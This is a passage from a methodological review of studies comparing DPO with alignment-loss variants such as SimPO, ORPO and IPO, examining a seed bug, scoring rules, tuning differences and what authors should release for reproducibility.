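The 20 versions include DPO itself, which leaves 19 comparisons against it and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performed worse. Xiaoyi Li concludes that changing the loss function yields about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

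The data don't support such a strong conclusion. A variant whose scores vary as much as DPO's would have to average about 6.2 points more than DPO to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO's 4.1-point lead has an ordinary 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points, and the correction widens it to about −2 to 10. The wider interval includes both no gain and a larger gain than most alignment papers report. The best and worst losses in the table are 15.7 points apart, which is also hard to reconcile with the "1 point" estimate.

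The test seems to be a poor measure of how well training worked. The training losses of two variants, SPPO and Cal-DPO, climbed as high as 84 and 45, while a normal DPO loss starts at about 0.69. Both variants still scored more than 2 points above DPO.

### Which runs the seed bug touched

Xiaoyi Li found the bug after the main experiments and reported it in detail. The training ran in PyTorch, where a component called DistributedSampler sets the order of the training examples. DistributedSampler has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and the study's code never passed it the run's seed. Nothing else in the supervised training was random, so changing the run's seed had no effect. DPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

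According to the appendix, the bug affected all the supervised methods in the main comparison (SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO) at every model size. The reruns covered only some of these combinations of method and model size.

| Parameters | Reruns after the fix |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | None |
| 1.5 billion | All five methods, three seeds each |
| 3 billion | One or two seeds for SFT, DPO, KTO and SimPO |
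| 7 billion | None |

Even the 3-billion-parameter row may include fewer reruns than it implies. Its seed-42 scores for DPO and SimPO are probably from the old runs, because they match the original scores to two decimals although the corrected code should have shuffled the data differently. At 1.5 billion parameters, the seed-42 scores did change.

In the reruns at 1.5 billion parameters, all five methods had lower averages but ranked in the same order. SimPO's average fell most, from 43.4% to 38.7%, and all three of its new runs scored below the old figure. Without the fix, the study would have reported 43.4% with a standard deviation of zero.

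The bug's effect on the 100 runs behind the 20-variant result is less clear. For 12 of the 20 variants, the final training loss was identical to the last digit across all five seeds, which the appendix attributes to the same bug. Identical models should give identical answers under greedy decoding, yet every variant has a spread between seeds, from 0.6 to 5.1 points. The paper doesn't explain this spread or report repeating these runs.

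The p-values depend on DPO's standard deviation, which is 2.3 points in the 20-variant experiment and about 0.7 in the corrected reruns. With the smaller figure, ORPO's lead would easily pass the corrected threshold. Three reruns give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so this doesn't prove that ORPO is better. But IPO did beat DPO in the reruns. It averaged 52.2% to DPO's 49.1%, and its worst run was 2.4 points above DPO's best. "None of 20 variants beat DPO" is therefore an unreliable summary even of this one study.

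### SimPO's jump from last place to first

SimPO did worst with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and best with the 7-billion-parameter one, where it scored 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Xiaoyi Li attributes the reversal to scale, but several other things could have contributed.

One possible explanation is SimPO's settings. The paper says that every variant ran with its published defaults, but it lists a β of 0.1 for SimPO, and Meng and colleagues used 2.0 or 2.5. The target margin γ was 0.5, which is within their range. The SimPO loss compares γ with β times the difference in average log-probability, so the ratio γ/β sets how large that difference must be to reach the target. The ratio is below 1 in the released models but 5 here, so the preferred answer's tokens must be, on average, about 148 times ($e^5$) as likely as the rejected answer's. The model can rarely reach that target, so training keeps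 widening the gap on pairs that are already far enough apart. This could explain much of the 11.5-point deficit, but not why the same settings came first at 7 billion parameters.

The scoring rule explains part of that. The study's main scores come from a strict rule, which counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. An appendix adds a lenient rule, which looks for a number anywhere in the text. These are the results for the largest model:

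| Method | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under the lenient rule, SimPO drops from first place to fourth, 4 points behind DPO. A lenient rule should not normally find fewer correct answers than a strict one, but the evaluation software's lenient rule takes the last number in the text. SimPO's model may often have given the right answer and then kept writing. This explanation is more likely than Xiaoyi Li's, which is that SimPO's higher strict score is a sign of excellent formatting.

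For the 3-billion-parameter model, whether training helped depends on the rule. Under the strict rule, the untrained model scored 10.7%, and SFT and DPO raised this to 18.0% and 16.5%. Under the lenient rule, the untrained model scored 62.9%, and all three methods with published scores lowered this to between 40% and 45%.

Full training of the largest model, at 7 billion parameters, was beyond the available hardware, so every run at that size used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The main runs at smaller sizes updated all the weights. To check whether this mattered, Xiaoyi Li also ran LoRA on the 3-billion-parameter model and found almost no difference. However, the LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO match the original full-training scores down to a single test question, which is surprising enough that someone should check the files. Because of the seed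 bug, each method's score at 7 billion parameters also effectively comes from one training run.

SimPO's deficit at 1.5 billion parameters didn't carry over to other tests either. The five methods in the main comparison with MATH scores were within 0.54 points of each other, and SimPO came second. MATH has 5,000 problems, so gaps that small are noise. The study is good evidence that GSM8K rankings don't generalize, but much weaker evidence about which alignment method to use.

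### Eight methods with the same pipeline

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) put far more effort than Xiaoyi Li into making the comparison fair in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Their experiments took about 651 GPU-days on A100s, while Li's whole study took about 10 on H100s.

DPO starts from an SFT model. ORPO, as published, starts from the base model and adds the SFT loss to its preference loss, so it needs only one training stage. ASFT does the same. Gorbatovski and colleagues first removed this difference by giving ORPO and ASFT a separate SFT stage and dropping the SFT term from their losses. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 14.8 to 24.1, compared with 23.4 for DPO. A paper that compared DPO with ORPO as published would have found an 8.6-point gap that had little to do with how the two losses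 use preferences.

ORPO and ASFT also lacked a β, so the researchers added one. Tuning it raised the length-controlled win rate by another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in the main Llama 8B setup. All eight methods then used the same SFT model and preference data within each setup, with searches over at least six values of β and up to four learning rates.

The hyperparameter searches were similar but not equal. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 18 configurations for DPO on Llama 8B but 7 for SimPO, because they kept SimPO's learning rate and γ/β ratio close to those in the SimPO paper. They chose the best settings by AlpacaEval 2 score, then reported results on the same benchmark. They don't report repeated training runs.

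After this equalization, the clearest remaining difference was between two types of loss. ORPO and ASFT show it best because they use the same score for an answer:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the model's probability for the answer, normalized for length. ORPO is pairwise, meaning that its loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. ASFT is pointwise, so it pushes each score separately:

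$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_w) - \beta\, r(y_l)\big), \qquad L_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, r(y_l)\big)$$

If training raises the scores of the preferred and rejected responses by the same amount, the loss of a pairwise method such as ORPO stays the same, while the loss of a pointwise method such as ASFT changes. The other pairwise methods are DPO, IPO and SimPO, and the other pointwise methods are APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO. The table gives the range of scores within each group.

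| Model and test | Pairwise methods | Pointwise methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries of Reddit posts (win rate) | 90.2 to 91.6 | 87.2 to 92.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.0 to 21.5 | 13.5 to 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mean of six math tests | 28.9 to 30.2 | 28.4 to 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mean of six math tests | 31.5 to 32.8 | 30.8 to 31.0 |

The groups separate completely on Llama 8B, on Mistral 7B (for both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard), and on the 14B math average. They overlap on the summaries and on 7B math, and the general chat results for Llama 3B are mixed. For Llama 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report p = 0.014, or 1/70, which is the smallest p-value the test can give because only one of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four puts the top four together. The separation at 14B comes from the average, and on GSM8K alone, the pointwise Cal-DPO scored highest.

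More convincing evidence comes from two extra ways of scoring answers, each tested in a pairwise and a pointwise version. The pairwise version had the higher math average in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

They suggest that pointwise losses waste a model's capacity on moving all the scores for a prompt up or down. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither type of loss works well, so a performance gap should appear only at intermediate difficulty. A toy experiment with tiny neural networks, averaged over 1,000 seeds, showed this pattern. But such gaps are easy to explain after the fact, because nobody can tell beforehand how difficult a dataset will be for a given model.

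The pairwise methods also differed from one another on Mistral. SimPO scored 22.3 on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9, with intervals that don't overlap, but IPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval (24.5 to 23.1). The methods were harder to tell apart on Llama 8B.

The GSM8K results from Gorbatovski and colleagues also help to explain why SimPO ranked first in Xiaoyi Li's study. They tuned SimPO's β over 11 values on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and measured 78.9% for SimPO and 83.0% for DPO, the same 4-point deficit that Xiaoyi Li found under lenient scoring. SimPO did best with a β of 20, the highest value tried and 200 times the one in the 20-variant study.

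### Seventeen algorithms and 3,500 runs

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared a wider range of methods, including classic reinforcement learning. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tuned every algorithm with the same search, trying three values for each of three hyperparameters, which they chose after consulting the methods' developers. The study took over 3,500 runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips.

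The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Gemma judge preferred the trained model to the SFT model. Best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers, and REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement-learning method from 1992.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
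| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the "consistently top-performing" algorithms, but on the second task it barely beat the SFT model and trailed DPO by 18 points. With 200 prompts per comparison, a difference of less than about 9 points between two methods could be chance. IPO's gap to DPO is too large to be chance, but the top four methods on summaries are not clearly distinct.

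Another concern is the judge, which Spangher and colleagues estimate is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that always gave the better answer would win about 70% of comparisons, but GRPO won 75%. The excess could be due to chance, or the judge may be more accurate when the two answers differ greatly in quality. It may also favor trained models, since their training signal came from a smaller Gemma reward model.

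The study has limited relevance to whether DPO variants help, because it doesn't include SimPO or ORPO and it tests online DPO instead of the version in most alignment papers. It does show that an equal search doesn't make all methods perform equally well, since several scored no better than the SFT model.

The paper is also hard to audit. Its abstract lists 17 algorithms, its introduction 16, and its table of win rates 18. The figure of 16 may be left over from *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, apparently an earlier version of the study, which benchmarked that many. The search described in the current paper accounts for fewer than half of the 3,500 runs.

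### Do the variants add anything?

These repeats could mean that most variants add nothing to a well-tuned DPO. Besides the 20-variant study, some support comes from teams that were only looking for a baseline. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tried IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on two review-writing tasks, found no consistent improvement over DPO, and used DPO for everything else. The result is more credible because the team had no stake in any of the four, but they measured word overlap with real reviews, a crude guide to quality.

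The gains may instead be real but depend on data, scale and tuning. Reports from the developers of new variants are weak evidence for this. *Rethinking DPO* (2025), for instance, reports that its Bounded-DPO "consistently outperforms other methods" across datasets, model sizes and benchmarks, but also says that limited GPU capacity prevented tests on a broader range of models and algorithms. The SimPO retraining and the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses are better evidence, because neither finding favored a new method that the researchers themselves had proposed.

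The two readings predict different results when someone repeats a method under nearly the same conditions, as happened with SimPO. Meng et al. and Gorbatovski et al. both trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback, and evaluated it on Arena-Hard. SimPO's lead over DPO was 7.5 points in the original study and 2.5 points in the new one, where the intervals overlap. The comparison isn't exact because the new study used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3. But DPO's score rose by 3.1 points and SimPO's fell by 1.9, which is what better tuning of the baseline would produce. The best β for DPO in the new study was 0.003. Qu et al., Mahadik et al. and Pan et al. each found cases where DPO did best at the lowest value they tried, 0.01 or 0.005, so even careful earlier comparisons may have understated DPO's performance.

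The evidence therefore suggests that some design choices, such as a separate SFT stage or a pairwise loss, make a repeatable difference. But a new pairwise variant usually beats a well-tuned DPO by a few points at most, and it can do worse than DPO on some models or benchmarks. The claim that no variant helps is too strong, since the main study behind it could have missed gains of 4 points.

The ranking of methods may also depend on the dataset, which a comparison on a single dataset cannot detect. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets using DPO throughout, partly because different methods need different data. If that is right, a ranking of methods on UltraFeedback reflects the dataset as well as the methods. Interconnects' 2024 newsletter *RLHF roundup* gives an idea of how much the method alone matters, reporting a 1.2-point gain from switching to PPO with the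 data unchanged.

If Meng and colleagues' explanation of SimPO is right, length averaging should help most when the preferred and rejected answers differ in length. To study how length distorts DPO's rewards, Lu and colleagues drew two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer is always longer and one in which it is always shorter. Training tuned DPO and SimPO models on both sets, and on a third set with matched lengths, would test the explanation. If SimPO's lead were the same on all three, the explanation would be wrong.

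### What authors need to release

The three kinds of repeat need different materials.

| To let others do this | Release this |
|---|---|
| Re-score the models | The benchmark answers, each verdict, the judge's exact name and prompt, and the trained weights |
| Retrain them | The exact preference pairs, the starting model, the training code, all settings and seeds, and the software versions |
| Run a fair new comparison | The search range for every method, the score of every configuration tried, and the rule for choosing among them |

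Meng and colleagues had published their data and settings, so Li and Xu could retrain SimPO, but they still had to pick the rebuilt preference data instead of the original set. Reporting each dataset's fixed version number beside each score would prevent mix-ups.

The reproducibility statement by Oh and colleagues is a good example to follow. They released the code, judge prompts and settings for their grid, along with the dataset splits, preprocessing and evaluation commands. The statement doesn't mention the trained weights or the models' answers, and without those, a reader who wants to try another judge would have to retrain everything. Spangher and colleagues published their best hyperparameters but withheld the details of their computing setup "for privacy reasons", so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly.

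Releasing a model's answers takes much less storage than releasing its weights. A full set of answers for AlpacaEval 2 is 805 texts of about 2,000 characters each, or less than 2 megabytes, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 gigabytes.

Releasing one run per method doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which covers the older two-stage approach, trained its SFT, reward and PPO models with four seeds at each of three sizes. Few teams can afford this with large models, but any team can publish the scores of all its runs, including failed runs and baseline runs.

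The release should also include each run's training log. A log takes up little space, and readers can use it to check whether changing the seed had any effect. In Xiaoyi Li's study, identical final losses alone raised doubts about the 20-variant result. The study's code, settings and raw evaluation outputs are public, so others can try to find out why those supposedly identical runs got different scores.
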